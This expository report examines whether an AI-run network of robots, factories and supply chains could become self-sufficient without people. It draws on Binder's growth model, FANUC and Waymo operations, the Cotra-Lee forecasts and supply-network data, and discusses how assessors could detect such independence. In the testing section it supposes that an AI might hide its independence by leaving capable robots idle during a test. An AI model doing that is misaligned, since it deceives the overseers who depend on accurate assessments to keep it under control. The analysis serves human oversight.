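Almost any machine can copy itself if its suppliers do enough of the manufacturing. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that copies itself just by inserting a fuse into an otherwise finished robot. In their development plan, a robot would copy itself first from finished parts, then from metal bars and sheets, and finally from ores and soil.

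The Autofac, proposed in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, falls between the first two steps. It would be a metal shed about a metre across and 50 kg in weight, filled with miniature machine tools and a two-armed robot 30 cm tall. AI software in a distant data centre would run it, with occasional help from a person. It would build another Autofac in about five weeks from a 60 kg package of steel castings, electronics and other parts.

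Feynman estimates that a machinist would take a year to build a second machine shop. A professional machinist agreed, which Feynman calls weak evidence. Tools at a fifth of the usual size work five times as fast, and a robot working around the clock puts in four times the hours, but Feynman doubles the time because the robot would be clumsy. The robot would therefore need a tenth of a year (1/5 × 1/4 × 2) to build the second shop.

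He bases the contents of the package on the proportions of materials in the US economy. Steel makes up 92 per cent by weight, lubricant and cutting fluid make up 6 per cent, and the remaining 2 per cent includes copper wire, grinding wheels and electronics. He imagines setting down one Autofac on a barren part of Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. The machines would multiply, build windmills and a steel mill, and number a billion after three years.

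Each would still need a "starter pack" of about a kilogram of parts that it couldn't make from steel. A billion starter packs would weigh a million tons and would all have to come from industry elsewhere.

The steel would also need a large plant. A small batch of molten steel loses heat too quickly, so Feynman guesses that a mill must melt at least a cubic metre at a time, enough for 100 Autofacs. At five batches a day, one mill could supply 15,000 machines. The smallest sensible network is therefore much larger than its smallest machine, even for the material Feynman considers easiest.

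Feynman writes that the smallest technological system able to reproduce itself physically is the entire economy. His Autofac therefore takes inputs from the economy, and he doesn't claim that it is self-sufficient. One reader objected that this cannot be literally true, because an economy could still reproduce itself without pianos, piano factories or piano teachers, and with five models of car instead of a thousand.

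Another reader, who had worked on automated machining, stressed how much the network could not do without. Being able to make almost any metal part would be valuable but wouldn't make the network self-sufficient, because it would also need circuit boards, chips, plastics, lubricants, furnace linings and corrosion-resistant coatings. Each would require equipment that ordinary metalworking cannot produce, and "things just snowball from there". But he suggested some ways to shorten the list. Shafts could turn on a film of pressurised oil instead of hardened steel balls, and hydraulic drives could replace many electric motors and their electronics.

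Together, the two objections lead to much the same answer as the argument over the automated enclave. A network without people could drop the sectors that serve consumers, but it would still need most of heavy industry and probably chipmaking. It would be much smaller than the world economy but much larger than a 100-ton seed.

The first network able to do without people might also be far larger than the smallest possible one. The reader who mentioned pianos pointed out that simplicity mainly saves design effort. If AI becomes good at engineering, that saving will matter less, and he would then expect the economy to grow more complicated.

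### How fast could an automated economy grow?

Binder starts with the whole economy and works out how quickly it could expand if machines did all the work. He assumes that AI can do any cognitive job at a competitive cost, and argues that such AI could also operate robots. He assumes no further advances in technology.

Binder uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, the latest available, which divide the economy into 402 industries. Companion tables record the equipment and buildings each industry holds. He then applies the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can grow.

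In a simple form, the method looks for the largest growth rate, g, that satisfies:

x = Ax + gKx

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry, A is the input matrix from the eigenvalue test, and K gives the equipment each industry must own per unit of yearly output. The equation divides output between what production uses up and what goes into new equipment, with nothing left for consumers.

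In an invented economy with one product, making each unit uses up 0.4 units, which leaves 0.6 to invest. If a unit of yearly output requires 0.9 units of equipment, the growth rate g is 0.6/0.9, or 67 per cent a year. If new equipment started work at once, the economy would double in about a year.

With the real tables, Binder also finds a doubling time of roughly a year. Construction delays lengthen it, but it stays well under two years. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes the result, because they account for a small fraction of total output. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would bring the doubling time closer to two years. Tables for other advanced economies give comparable results. The NASA team also used a doubling time of one year, but as a trial figure, so its agreement with Binder's result isn't evidence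 for either.

The economy grows much more slowly today because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would make little sense without workers to staff them. If factories could build their own workers, investors would have reason to put far more back into production. Binder calculates that the economy would double every 20 months even if half of all output went to human needs.

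Growth would be slower at first, because the necessary robots and factories don't yet exist. In a separate 71-sector model of the transition, overall production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

None of this gives a minimum size for the network. If every number in x were a millionth as large, the equation would still hold, with the same growth rate. But the network would then include things like a millionth of a steel mill or chip foundry, which nobody can build.

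Binder's result is more useful for deciding which industries a network could leave out. An economy growing at the maximum rate would make machinery, materials, energy and factories. He notes that this rate doesn't depend on whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters.

The tables may not show some of the industries that matter most. Even with 402 categories, they combine many products in each category and record them in dollars. A table might show that a factory bought $1 million of machinery, but not that one $5,000 part came from the only firm able to make it. That part would barely affect a growth calculation, but if making it required people and nothing could replace it, the whole network would depend on people too.

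The United States also buys components abroad. One of Feynman's readers raised this about his figures, citing electronics from China and Taiwan. A network modelled on US industry would need the foreign plants that make these components, or copies of them.

Chipmaking might also expand more slowly than other industries, even with very capable AI in charge. Binder's test with tenfold costs doesn't settle this, because it addresses the expense of a chip foundry rather than the years needed to build and tune one. Suppose chip output doubled every three years and everything else doubled every year. After six years, the network would make 64 times as many robot bodies but only four times as many chips. Each robot would have to run on a sixteenth as many chips as before, or growth would slow to the pace of the chip industry.

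A network of fixed size needs only enough chips to replace those that fail, so slow growth in chipmaking would not by itself make the network dependent on people.

### If people must still do one task in 20

Binder argues that production could grow 20-fold even if people still had to do one task in 20, but an economy that grew this way would still depend on people. At one doubling a year, it would reach the 20-fold limit in a little over four years.

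Suppose 100 million people work in the economy at the start, 5 million of them on the task that machines cannot do. By the time output has grown 20-fold, all 100 million are doing that task, because each unit of output still requires as much of this work as before. The larger network is therefore no less dependent on its workers.

The 20-fold figure also assumes that workers can switch to whatever task remains. Lee's chip engineers give reason to doubt this, because nobody can replace them at short notice. If only 10 million people could learn the remaining task in the example, output could at most double before labour ran short. Binder's argument is strongest when the last human jobs are easy to learn. Machines also seem likely to take over these jobs soonest, unless the work requires unusual dexterity.

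### From directed workers to robot factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, suggests how today's economy might come to need no human labour. In the first stage, AI directs human workers, who might wear cameras, as in Cotra's example.

Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Better individual performance would roughly double output, better-run firms would triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs would double it again. Multiplying these gains may count some of them twice, since a well-run firm may be productive partly because it gets better work out of its employees. At this stage people would have handed over most of the decisions but still be doing much of the physical work, so the network would be far from self-sufficient.

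In the second stage, robots and other machines gradually take over the physical work. Forethought expects a set of factories to reproduce as a group, without any single robot copying itself. Each factory would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines. People would keep only the jobs where they had a strong comparative advantage, until robots became better at everything.

The note's rough estimate is that the number of robots would at first double in about a year, although its appendix also gives a figure of a few years. One of its two methods compares the value US manufacturing produces in a year with the value of the sector's equipment and buildings. The ratio is about one to two, which suggests a doubling time of two years, and better AI management might shorten this to a year or less. Forethought credits Binder, among others, with suggesting this approach, so its estimate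 is not fully independent of his.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines build things on a very small scale. Forethought thinks doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, because small organisms multiply quickly. Fruit fly populations, for example, can double in days.

Nanotechnology could also make the smallest self-sufficient network far smaller. Freitas and Merkle describe a microscopic manipulator arm with about 50 parts that could in theory assemble its own weight in about four seconds. If machines like that could make computer components as well as copies of themselves, a network would no longer need a $10 billion chip foundry. However, the arm is only a design, and chips still come from large factories with long supply chains.

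## How close are today's robots and factories to maintaining one another?

No documented factory or robot fleet in 2026 could maintain itself without people. Machines can make goods or carry passengers for long stretches on their own, but people do nearly all the repairs and still work throughout the supply chain. The best evidence comes from FANUC, a Japanese company whose robots help build its robots; Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company; and experiments with modular robots at Columbia University.

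| Job | Best documented case | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | FANUC machines parts unattended through nights and weekends; Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver | Supervise the machines; advise cars that get stuck |
| Charging | A humanoid swapped its own battery in a company demonstration | Recharge robotaxis at depots |
| Fault recovery | Machine tools adjust for wear and stop when a tool breaks | Decide what to do next, and restart the machine |
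| Repair | Columbia's robots dropped a dead module and picked up another | Steer those robots; do the repairs in factories and depots |
| Spare parts | FANUC makes many of its robots' parts in highly automated plants | Look after the machines that make the parts |
| Building new robots | FANUC's robots assemble robots | Supervise, clean and maintain the plant |
| Supplying the robot factory | FANUC makes its own motors, sensors and controllers | Help assemble some of the machines that make the parts; work in the industries that supply metal and chips |

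### Factories that run unattended

FANUC's robot factory near Mount Fuji is the usual example of "lights-out" manufacturing, in which a plant runs with nobody inside and so needs no lighting. Machine Design's *Barely There* (2023) repeats an estimate that robots there build 50 robots every 24 hours and can run unattended for up to 30 days.

The 30-day figure may be quite old. *Direct input and output system* (Kusuda, 2008) described a FANUC system for 720 hours (30 days) of continuous unattended manufacturing. The account relies on an interview with Tetsuro Mori, who created the system's material-handling equipment, so it isn't independent evidence. FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* now makes a more modest claim, that the plants that machine parts for its robots can run unmanned for long hours, including nights and weekends.

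Outsiders have described a few people at work there. Tilley, of the consultancy McKinsey, mentions four workers per shift supervising the robots at one plant. Anderson (2014), in *More Robots = More Jobs*, joined a customer tour of another of the company's factories and saw long rows of untended machines and a single worker, who carried what looked like cleaning or lubricating equipment. The presence of staff doesn't contradict the 30-day figure, because lubrication can probably wait a few weeks, though not indefinitely.

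A current example is a machine-tool plant in Shenyang, north-east China. Two reporters from the state news agency Xinhua visited at ten at night and found almost nobody there (武 and 洪, 2026, *探访“黑灯工厂”*). Driverless carts brought workpieces to more than ten large machining centres, and robot arms loaded them. A workshop director told the reporters that one person used to look after two machines at most and had to load them by hand. The plant can run around the clock, but the reporters don't say what its longest run without staff has been or who repairs the machines.

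The same reporters visited an ore-processing plant belonging to the steelmaker Ansteel. Robots inspect and clean the nearly empty building, but the plant still needs operators, who now control the whole process from a room two kilometres away.

The few people who remain in highly automated plants often do the work that keeps the plant running. At a Philips razor factory in the Netherlands, nine employees work alongside 128 robot arms. They check finished razors, step in when an arm fails or needs calibrating, and reprogram the lines for each new model, according to *A oscuras y sin empleados* in the Argentine newspaper La Gaceta. The article also reports that technicians supervise a Xiaomi phone plant in Beijing entirely from outside the production area. It is a second-hand source, and its output figures for the Xiaomi plant are inconsistent. It gives both one phone a second and ten million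 a year, which is about one every three seconds.

Machines can recover from some faults by themselves. At Fabco-Air, a Florida company that makes pneumatic parts, staff set up the machine tools during the day and leave them running all night and all weekend. Robots pass the finished parts to cameras that measure them. The system adjusts for tool wear, sets bad parts aside and can stop a machine if a tool breaks. An operator then checks a phone app and decides whether the problem justifies a trip to the factory. Jerry Perez of FANUC America told Machine Design that nobody had yet automated the next step, turning a maintenance diagram into instructions for fixing the machine.

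FANUC has also brought much of its robots' supply chain in-house. It makes motors, amplifiers and controllers at two sites in central Japan and sensors for the motors at a third in the far south. It also casts metal, presses sheet metal and moulds plastic. In the amplifier factory, robots do every step from mounting the circuit boards to testing.

FANUC comes closer than most companies to a network that supplies itself, but it still depends on human labour, both inside the network and where outside supplies enter it. Its Roboshot moulding machines make plastic parts for its motors and controllers, and workers help to assemble the Roboshots, lifting heavy parts together with robots. The company's list of factories includes no mine, steelworks or chip plant.

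### A robotaxi fleet and its depots

Waymo's cars drive without anyone behind the wheel, but people still advise, charge, clean and repair them. When a car's software can't resolve a situation, it sends a request to a remote agent, whose advice it can use or reject. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which provide more than 400,000 rides a week.

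Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or less than two minutes per ride, including time spent waiting for requests. If each agent works 40 hours a week, Waymo needs almost 300 of them. Some coverage has confused the number on duty with the number employed.

Half of the agents are in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Agents in the United States also handle collisions and arrange towing. In rare cases, some US staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, but Waymo told Congress that they had done this only in training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

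These are all company figures. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven US operators asking, among other things, how often people intervene. Senator Markey's office (2026) later complained of a "stunning lack of transparency". An outsider therefore can't tell how well the fleet would operate if nobody answered its requests for help.

Waymo has relied on people for physical work at its depots around San Francisco. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* draws on an interview with a contractor there who parked and recharged the cars, collected their data and fixed technical problems. Other workers cleaned the cars, and one had to remove two pig heads that a customer had left in the back.

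Jalopnik reports that Waymo has more than 3,800 cars in 14 cities and about 70 staff at each depot, but gives no source for the staffing figure. If every city has at least one depot of that size, Waymo's depots need at least 980 workers, or roughly one for every four cars. That would be more than three times the number of remote agents.

Waymo's fleet would not run for long without its depots. Waymo reports four million miles a week, an average of about 190 miles a day for each car, so most cars would need charging within a day or two. Cleaning and tyre changes could wait longer. Some cars would stop before they needed charging because a passenger had left a door open. Min (2026) reports in *Waymo turns to humans to close robotaxi doors to keep vehicles moving* that Waymo pays gig workers to close the doors.

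Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, says that people still rotate the tyres, service the vehicles and build the charging stations (Burleigh, 2026, *Waymo co-CEO insists its robotaxis aren’t eliminating human jobs*). She has reason to emphasise this work because the company wants to reassure drivers who fear for their jobs, but the depot worker's account supports her on this point.

Waymo has automated the delivery of new cars to its Phoenix fleet, but people still repair and charge them. Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through US manufacturing* (2025) claims that the cars drive themselves out of the factory and can pick up passengers less than 30 minutes later.

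### Humanoids that build robots or change their own batteries

A humanoid robot could in principle do the depot worker's job. In July 2025 the Chinese company UBTech released a video of its Walker S2 humanoid swapping its own battery for a charged one. A few months earlier the American company Figure had announced a factory where it planned to use its humanoids to help build more of them. Neither UBTech's demonstration nor Figure's plan is evidence of routine work. UBTech's robot also needs a working charging station, which somebody has to install, supply with batteries and repair.

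Car makers are at a similarly early stage. The Czech site iDNES.cz reported in April 2026, in *Humanoidní roboti míří do automobilek*, that the first attempts to put humanoids to practical use in car plants are only now beginning and that most humanoid start-ups are far from a mass market. Hyundai plans to put Boston Dynamics humanoids to work in its Georgia plant from 2028, according to *China steht kurz vor der Eröffnung der ersten Fabrik*, on the German site Mein-MMO. The site also reports that some analysts expect at least one manufacturer to have a fully automated assembly line by 2030. Such a line could still depend on people for repairs and parts.

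FANUC's record is much stronger evidence that robots can build robots than anything humanoids have done so far. Its machines are mostly fixed arms in workplaces that engineers designed around them. Humanoids matter because they might take over the irregular jobs that people now do around such machines.

### Robots that replace their own parts

Wyder and colleagues built the Columbia robots from magnetic bars. Each bar is 28 cm long, can stretch to 43 cm and contains two motors, batteries and a small wireless controller. Its magnets swivel, so bars can join at almost any angle. A single bar can only crawl forwards and backwards.

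In the main experiment, six bars on a sloping track formed a triangle and a three-pointed star. These joined into one flat shape, which crawled off a ledge and folded itself into a pyramid. The pyramid picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster downhill. The team adjusted the track over 37 attempts while the operator learned the controls, and got its first pyramid on the sixth try after the last adjustment.

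A finished pyramid could also help make another by reaching down through a slot in a platform and lifting the bars below so they could join up underneath it. Once the team had settled on a setup, this worked in three of ten attempts.

The repair experiment depended on a safety feature that makes a bar contract fully and let go of its neighbours when its battery runs low. The walking pyramid latched onto a spare bar and dropped the dead one, which rolled away down the slope. The pyramid then toppled over twice to get into position to pick up the spare.

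To find out how much the operator contributed, the researchers simulated 2,000 runs in which the bars moved at random for 20 minutes. The flat six-bar shape formed in 44 per cent of the runs, but a pyramid never did. Wyder and colleagues argue that random movement would eventually have produced one, but the process would clearly be slow.

Columbia Engineering's *Robots that Grow by Consuming Other Robots* describes robots that can "heal", but each repair used up a bar that people had made and charged. Nothing in the experiment recharged or mended the bars that fell off. Each bar cost more than $200 in materials and contained motors, electronics and magnets from outside suppliers. The researchers acknowledge this limit, writing that such robots could sustain themselves given "a continued supply of robot material".

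Modules make repair simpler because a robot only has to replace a faulty bar rather than mend a motor. That could reduce the range of skills repair robots need, but the harder work would move to the factory that makes the modules and to its suppliers.

### Cotra and Lee's forecasts

In their 2026 conversation, Cotra and Lee consider much the same machines but make very different forecasts. Cotra thinks full self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

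They disagree partly about what is wrong with today's humanoids. Cotra says manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of them, but they are "not very useful right now". She suspects that poor software limits them more than poor bodies do, as she thinks it did with self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make existing designs useful fairly quickly, and the main question would be how many bodies the AIs need. For example, if production started at 10,000 a year and doubled annually, it would exceed 10 million a year after ten years, with about 20 million robots built in total.

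Lee thinks robots' bodies are inadequate too. Human hands have many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. Even a robot with good hands might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Once a prototype matches people, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots.

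Lee's caution comes from watching simpler machines. Six years before the conversation, he visited Starship, a company whose wheeled robots deliver lunch at four miles an hour. They seemed to work well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere, which Lee attributes to some mixture of reliability, upkeep and thin profit margins. He also recalls that ten years ago Waymo's software already handled 99 per cent of cases correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent.

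The Starship example is about whether robots are profitable. That matters to Cotra's forecast, even though a network that had lost its people would no longer have to make a profit, because her milestone requires the robots to be in place already. Somebody would have to build them while people were still available to do the same jobs. Cotra expects strong demand for AI chips to push companies to automate chipmaking. Lee doubts that replacing the staff of a chip factory would make it much faster, or therefore much more profitable.

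Cotra and Lee both allow for a route that doesn't depend on humanoid robots, in which very capable AI designs tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Cotra doesn't think anyone can put the probability of this very low, while Lee thinks the technology could take decades to develop.

### Thousands of people or tens of millions?

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees, though neither has an actual count. They disagree about how far the number will fall before it reaches zero. Cotra imagines millions of robots doing nearly all the physical work, with perhaps a few thousand people doing the rest. Lee still expects tens of millions of people to be needed, though he says he is unsure whether the right figure is millions or hundreds of millions.

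Lee's reason is that the leftover jobs are scattered, like the last 1 per cent of the work at his Chilean mine. Suppose 100,000 sites around the world each need one hour of human work a day. If the work were all in one place, 12,500 people on eight-hour shifts could do it. If the jobs come up without warning at sites far apart, each site needs its own person, for a total of 100,000. Keeping someone on call at every site day and night would take about 420,000 people working 40-hour weeks.

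Waymo can move half of its remote advice to the Philippines because advisers work over a network, but someone has to go to the car to shut its door. As AI takes over more decisions, the work left for people is therefore likely to be the kind that is hardest to concentrate in a few places.

The magazine's interviewer, Clara Collier, suggested to Cotra that a company might train an AI on the details of chipmaking because chips are so valuable, but would have less incentive to do this for each of the thousands of components further up the supply chain. Cotra replied that general-purpose robots would do most of the work on those components. She compared them with language models. Programmers first wrote separate software for arithmetic and chess, but training on a very broad range of material later made coding, conversation and essay writing possible at about the same time. She expects physical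 work to progress in the same way, from factory machines to self-driving cars to robots that can handle tasks nobody trained them for.

A robot like that could be stationed at the Chilean mine and do the last 1 per cent. It would answer Lee's argument, because the scattered jobs would no longer need separate inventions. With such robots, the number of people needed might also fall quite suddenly from millions to almost none, with only a short period in the thousands.

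Current robots offer limited support for this. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a research lab for the safety of physical AI, report that models trained on large and varied robot datasets still fail at new handling tasks and perform worse with unfamiliar objects and surroundings. A newer model, π0.5, was trained mostly on data from other robots and the web, which is roughly the broad training Cotra has in mind. It has done impressively well in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data, but repairing an unfamiliar machine is much harder than tidying a bedroom.

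Cotra and Lee largely agree about what would change their minds. Cotra would watch the quality of robot hands, the number of humanoids that factories produce and the share of chipmaking that machines do. If general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years, she would forecast a later date for the robot route. Lee would watch the cost of humanoids and how easy they are to repair. He concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned other machines to suit them, for example with bigger knobs. If the number of such robots rose rapidly, he would suspect he was wrong.

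The robotaxi depots provide some evidence for each view. As Lee expects, a specialised machine does the driving and people do the rest. An AI that ran the fleet would therefore need many workers in many cities, but few of them would be hard to replace, because the depot contractors get only about a week of training.

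## Could anyone tell that a network had become self-sufficient?

An inspector who spent a week at a robotaxi depot could list every job that people do there, but the list wouldn't show what would happen if those people stopped coming to work. Machines might take over some of the jobs after a few weeks of disruption, and other jobs might turn out to be unnecessary. To assess a whole network, the inspector would also have to work out what would happen without people at the power stations, factories and mines that supply the depot.

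### Why nobody can run the real test

Whether a network is self-sufficient depends on what would happen without people, which is hard to check while people are still at work. Even a mild version of Cotra's thought experiment, in which everyone suddenly dies, would be expensive and dangerous to run. If the staff of a power grid walked away, hospitals would lose electricity along with the robots. The test would also have to last longer than the network's stocks, since a month without people would reveal little about a network with four years of spare parts.

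A network can fail even if each of its plants passes a test on its own, although testing one plant at a time would be safer. Suppose ten plants share a depot that holds 12 spare motors, and each plant uses three motors a month. If outside deliveries stop for one plant, the depot can supply it for four months, so every plant passes a one-month test. If deliveries stop for all ten at once, they need 30 motors a month, and the depot is empty after 12 days.

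Failing a test wouldn't prove much either, because a network can adapt. A plant might stop on its first day without staff because nobody had programmed nearby robots to clear a jam, but the robots might learn to within a week. An AI trying to hide its independence could also leave capable robots idle during the test. No instrument can measure whether a worker is replaceable, whereas nuclear inspectors can weigh the material they are looking for.

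Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AIs do most of the research and development and many robots are at work, but nobody is sure whether the remaining people are replaceable. An assessor could then raise a false alarm, declaring a network self-sufficient when it still needs people, or make the error of missed closure, declaring it dependent when it no longer is.

### What companies and statisticians can see

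An assessor would have to know who supplies whom, and companies often don't know this about their own products. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) surveyed companies about older types of chip, and 97 companies that build chips into their products replied. According to BIS's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*, 44 per cent of them couldn't tell whether their products contained any chips from Chinese-owned foundries in China.

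Companies may not know who made the chips in their products because they buy them through distributors or inside finished components, and suppliers may treat the details as trade secrets. Taking the product apart often doesn't help, because the firm that designed a chip may have paid another to make it, and the chip may carry no sign of who did. A product can also contain too many chips to trace easily, and the average car in the survey had more than 1,700.

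Even the US military has trouble tracing its suppliers. GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, describes a five-year effort to trace the parts of the F-35 fighter jet. Officials had found the country of origin of the first two tiers of suppliers for 30,000 of the aircraft's 40,000 parts. But they estimated that they had this information for less than 10 per cent of all the suppliers of components and raw materials for those parts, mainly because no contract obliges suppliers to provide it. The government's procurement database lists the United States as the country of origin for 114 of 115 F-35 contracts, although some of the jets contained Chinese magnets.

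Companies in other industries also know little about their indirect suppliers. In *Supply chain risk pulse 2025*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 95 per cent of respondents could see risks at their direct suppliers, but only 42 per cent could see risks further up the chain. All these efforts concern where goods come from or what might interrupt their supply. Finding out whether making the goods requires people would be harder, because an assessor would have to identify each supplier and then study how it works.

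Official input-output tables cover the whole economy, but they are slow to appear and coarse. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) bases its detailed tables on an economic census conducted every five years. It released the latest set, the 2017 tables that Binder used, about six years after the year they describe (BEA 2023). An automated sector that doubled every year would have grown 64-fold in that time. BEA also publishes annual tables, but according to its *Benchmark Input-Output Accounts of the U.S. Economy, 2002* (2007), these covered only 65 industries at the time.

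The tables also group different products together. IMPLAN, a supplier of economic models, notes that BEA's detailed table has a single industry for generating, transmitting and distributing electricity. A solar farm that runs for months without a visitor therefore shares an entry with nuclear plants and power-line repair crews. The census returns behind the table are more detailed because they come from individual workplaces. But BEA (2023) says they record input costs by general category, so an irreplaceable $5,000 part might not show up in them either.

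### What Hungarian tax records show

Tax records can give a much more detailed picture where a country charges value added tax, because the authorities can record who sold to whom and for how much. *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2021) used anonymised Hungarian records to reconstruct the trade among 91,595 firms in 2017. It included a link between two firms only if one had supplied the other at least twice.

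They then removed one firm at a time in a computer model and calculated how the losses would spread. If a tyre maker loses its rubber supplier, its customers get fewer tyres and its other suppliers lose orders. Those firms pass on their own losses, and the calculation continues until output settles at a new level. A firm's score is the share of the country's output that its failure would affect if nobody replaced its sales or purchases.

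For their model, Diem and colleagues had to assume which inputs a firm could do without. For manufacturers and other producers of physical goods, they treated physical inputs as essential, so a tyre maker that lost half its rubber would lose at least half its output. They treated services such as consulting as non-essential, so losing them would reduce output by less. Traders and service firms could lose any single input and keep working, though less productively.

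Under these rules, 32 firms, or 0.035 per cent of the total, each put about 23 per cent of output at risk, while 99.8 per cent of firms each put less than 1 per cent at risk. The 32 included energy companies, makers of electrical equipment and chemicals, and machinery repairers. The largest was thousands of times the size of the smallest. About two-thirds of them depended on one another so heavily that if one failed, the rest would too. The others were mostly small firms that supplied this group.

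A network could therefore depend on people through an obscure firm, which a check of the largest employers or suppliers would probably miss.

But the score does not measure dependence on people. Diem and colleagues held labour and equipment fixed and removed the whole firm, whereas self-sufficiency depends on what happens when the people leave and the machines stay. A power company with no staff could score 23 per cent, while a chain of hairdressers with thousands of employees might score close to zero. Turning the score into a measure of human dependence would require data on how much each firm could produce without its staff, which tax records don't include.

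The results also depend on which inputs are assumed to be essential. When Diem and colleagues assumed that every input was essential for every firm, 66 firms each put about 42 per cent of output at risk, but this high-risk group disappeared when they assumed that none were. Someone assessing a robot network would be similarly unsure which inputs its machines could replace or do without.

Even a correct list would soon be out of date. Of the 32 riskiest firms in 2016, 12 had left the group by 2017 and 12 others had joined it. The model also leaves out imports and exports, a serious gap in a small country that trades a lot. A Hungarian factory that would stop without a German part could still look secure in the data.

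*Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2023) expanded the Hungarian network to 243,399 firms and showed how much detail the official tables lose. On average, two firms in the same industry had less than a quarter of their spending pattern in common. So if one electronics maker could run without people, we could infer little from that about another's supply chain.

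The United States would have difficulty copying the method because it is the only member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, without a value added tax. Researchers can try to estimate the missing transactions instead. *Reconstructing firm-level input-output networks from partial information* (2023) does this using firms' total revenues and spending and partial lists of their suppliers, but its estimates overstate how much the economy as a whole fluctuates.

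### How stockpiles can change the answer

Even with a perfect map of suppliers, an assessor would need to know the network's runway, which is how long it could run on stocks and spares after human input stopped. Suppose a network makes 98 per cent of its parts and gets the other 2 per cent, all chips, from a factory where people work. It holds enough spare chips for four years. If people disappeared, its machines could build their own chip plant, but this would take five years, so the spares would run out a year before the plant was finished and the network would fail.

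If the same network had six years of spares, its chip plant would open with a year's supply left. The network could then survive as long as the plant made chips at least as fast as the old ones failed. It makes 98 per cent of its parts in both cases, so nobody could tell from that figure whether it would survive.

| Change to the network | How long the chips last | Time until the plant opens | Result |
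|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 5 years | Fails |
| Two more years of spares | 6 years | 5 years | Survives |
| Plant already two years into construction | 4 years | 3 years | Survives |
| A fifth of the machines switched off to save chips | 5 years | 5 years | Just survives, if this doesn't delay the plant |

A network can become self-sufficient without any visible event. A company might start building the chip plant for ordinary commercial reasons, with people doing much of the work. After one year, four years of construction would remain, and the network would have just enough chips to last until the plant opened. If machines could finish the job, the network would become self-sufficient at that point, even though nobody had bought extra chips or lost a job that day.

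The network could also become dependent again. If it doubled the number of its machines without buying more spares, a six-year stock would last only three years. A fast-growing network might therefore be able to run only briefly without outside supplies, even while its factories were becoming more capable.

For every item that the network can't yet make, an assessor would have to compare how long the stock would last with how long the network would need to start making it. A six-year stock of chips wouldn't keep the network running if the lubricant ran out after six months and the machines needed a year to start producing more. Many of these stocks would be in the warehouses of firms that have no reason to publish their inventories.

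Efforts to make the economy more resilient could also let a network run longer without people. Diem and colleagues (2021) suggest requiring the riskiest firms to hold larger inventories and find backup suppliers. That would protect people from shortages, but it would also give a network more time to replace people if they left.

### Knowledge that isn't in the records

The five-year estimate for the chip plant assumes that the machines would know how to run it. Lee's example of a chip industry that has lost all its staff, from the conversation with Cotra, is a reason to doubt this. A network could own every machine and material a chip plant needs and still produce mostly scrap. Purchase records wouldn't show this weakness, so an assessor who relied on them could easily raise a false alarm.

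An assessor would need different evidence for each of Cotra's two replies. She expects that companies will already have trained AI systems on the specialists' knowledge, which an assessor could in principle check while people are still there. Lee suspects that machines already do most of the routine work in chip plants, and that people are there to fix occasional faults that require very specific knowledge, often at night. If a plant kept having faults but stopped calling its engineers, that would be good evidence that the AI had learned their job.

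A year without calls would still leave some doubt, because some faults are rare. Suppose a plant is prone to 50 kinds of fault, each occurring about once in 20 years. Two or three of them would happen in a typical year. An AI could handle all of those and still be untested on more than 40 others.

Cotra's other reply, that a capable enough AI could teach itself the job, is much harder to check in advance, because the AI would do most of the learning after the people had gone. The network would also use up spare parts while the AI learned. In the example, six years of spares would be just enough if the AI needed six months to get the new chip plant working properly, but the network would run out of chips two years too early if the AI needed three years.

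New chip factories could provide some evidence before then. Lee suspects that the main obstacle to making more chips in the United States may be the difficulty of transferring expertise from Taiwan. If an AI brought an American factory up to normal output with hardly any experienced engineers, that would support Cotra's view. In that case, an assessor who assumed that this expertise must always come from people could fail to notice that a network had become self-sufficient.

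### Partial tests and their likely errors

Removing suppliers in a model is the cheapest and safest method, since nothing real has to stop. It usually errs by failing to recognize that a network is self-sufficient. In the Hungarian model, firms never find new suppliers or redesign their products, so a robot network might recover from a loss that the model treats as permanent. A model that omits imports or tacit knowledge may make the opposite error, showing a network surviving when the lack of a foreign part or a specialist would stop it.

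Stress tests simulate many combinations of losses instead of removing one firm at a time. In their later study, Diem and colleagues generated 1,000 versions of the shock that Hungary suffered in early 2020. Each industry lost the same amount of capacity in every version, but the losses were distributed differently among its firms. The fall in national output ranged from 10.5 to 15.3 per cent. The estimate from industry-level data was 9.6 per cent every time, which was 37 per cent below the largest of these losses.

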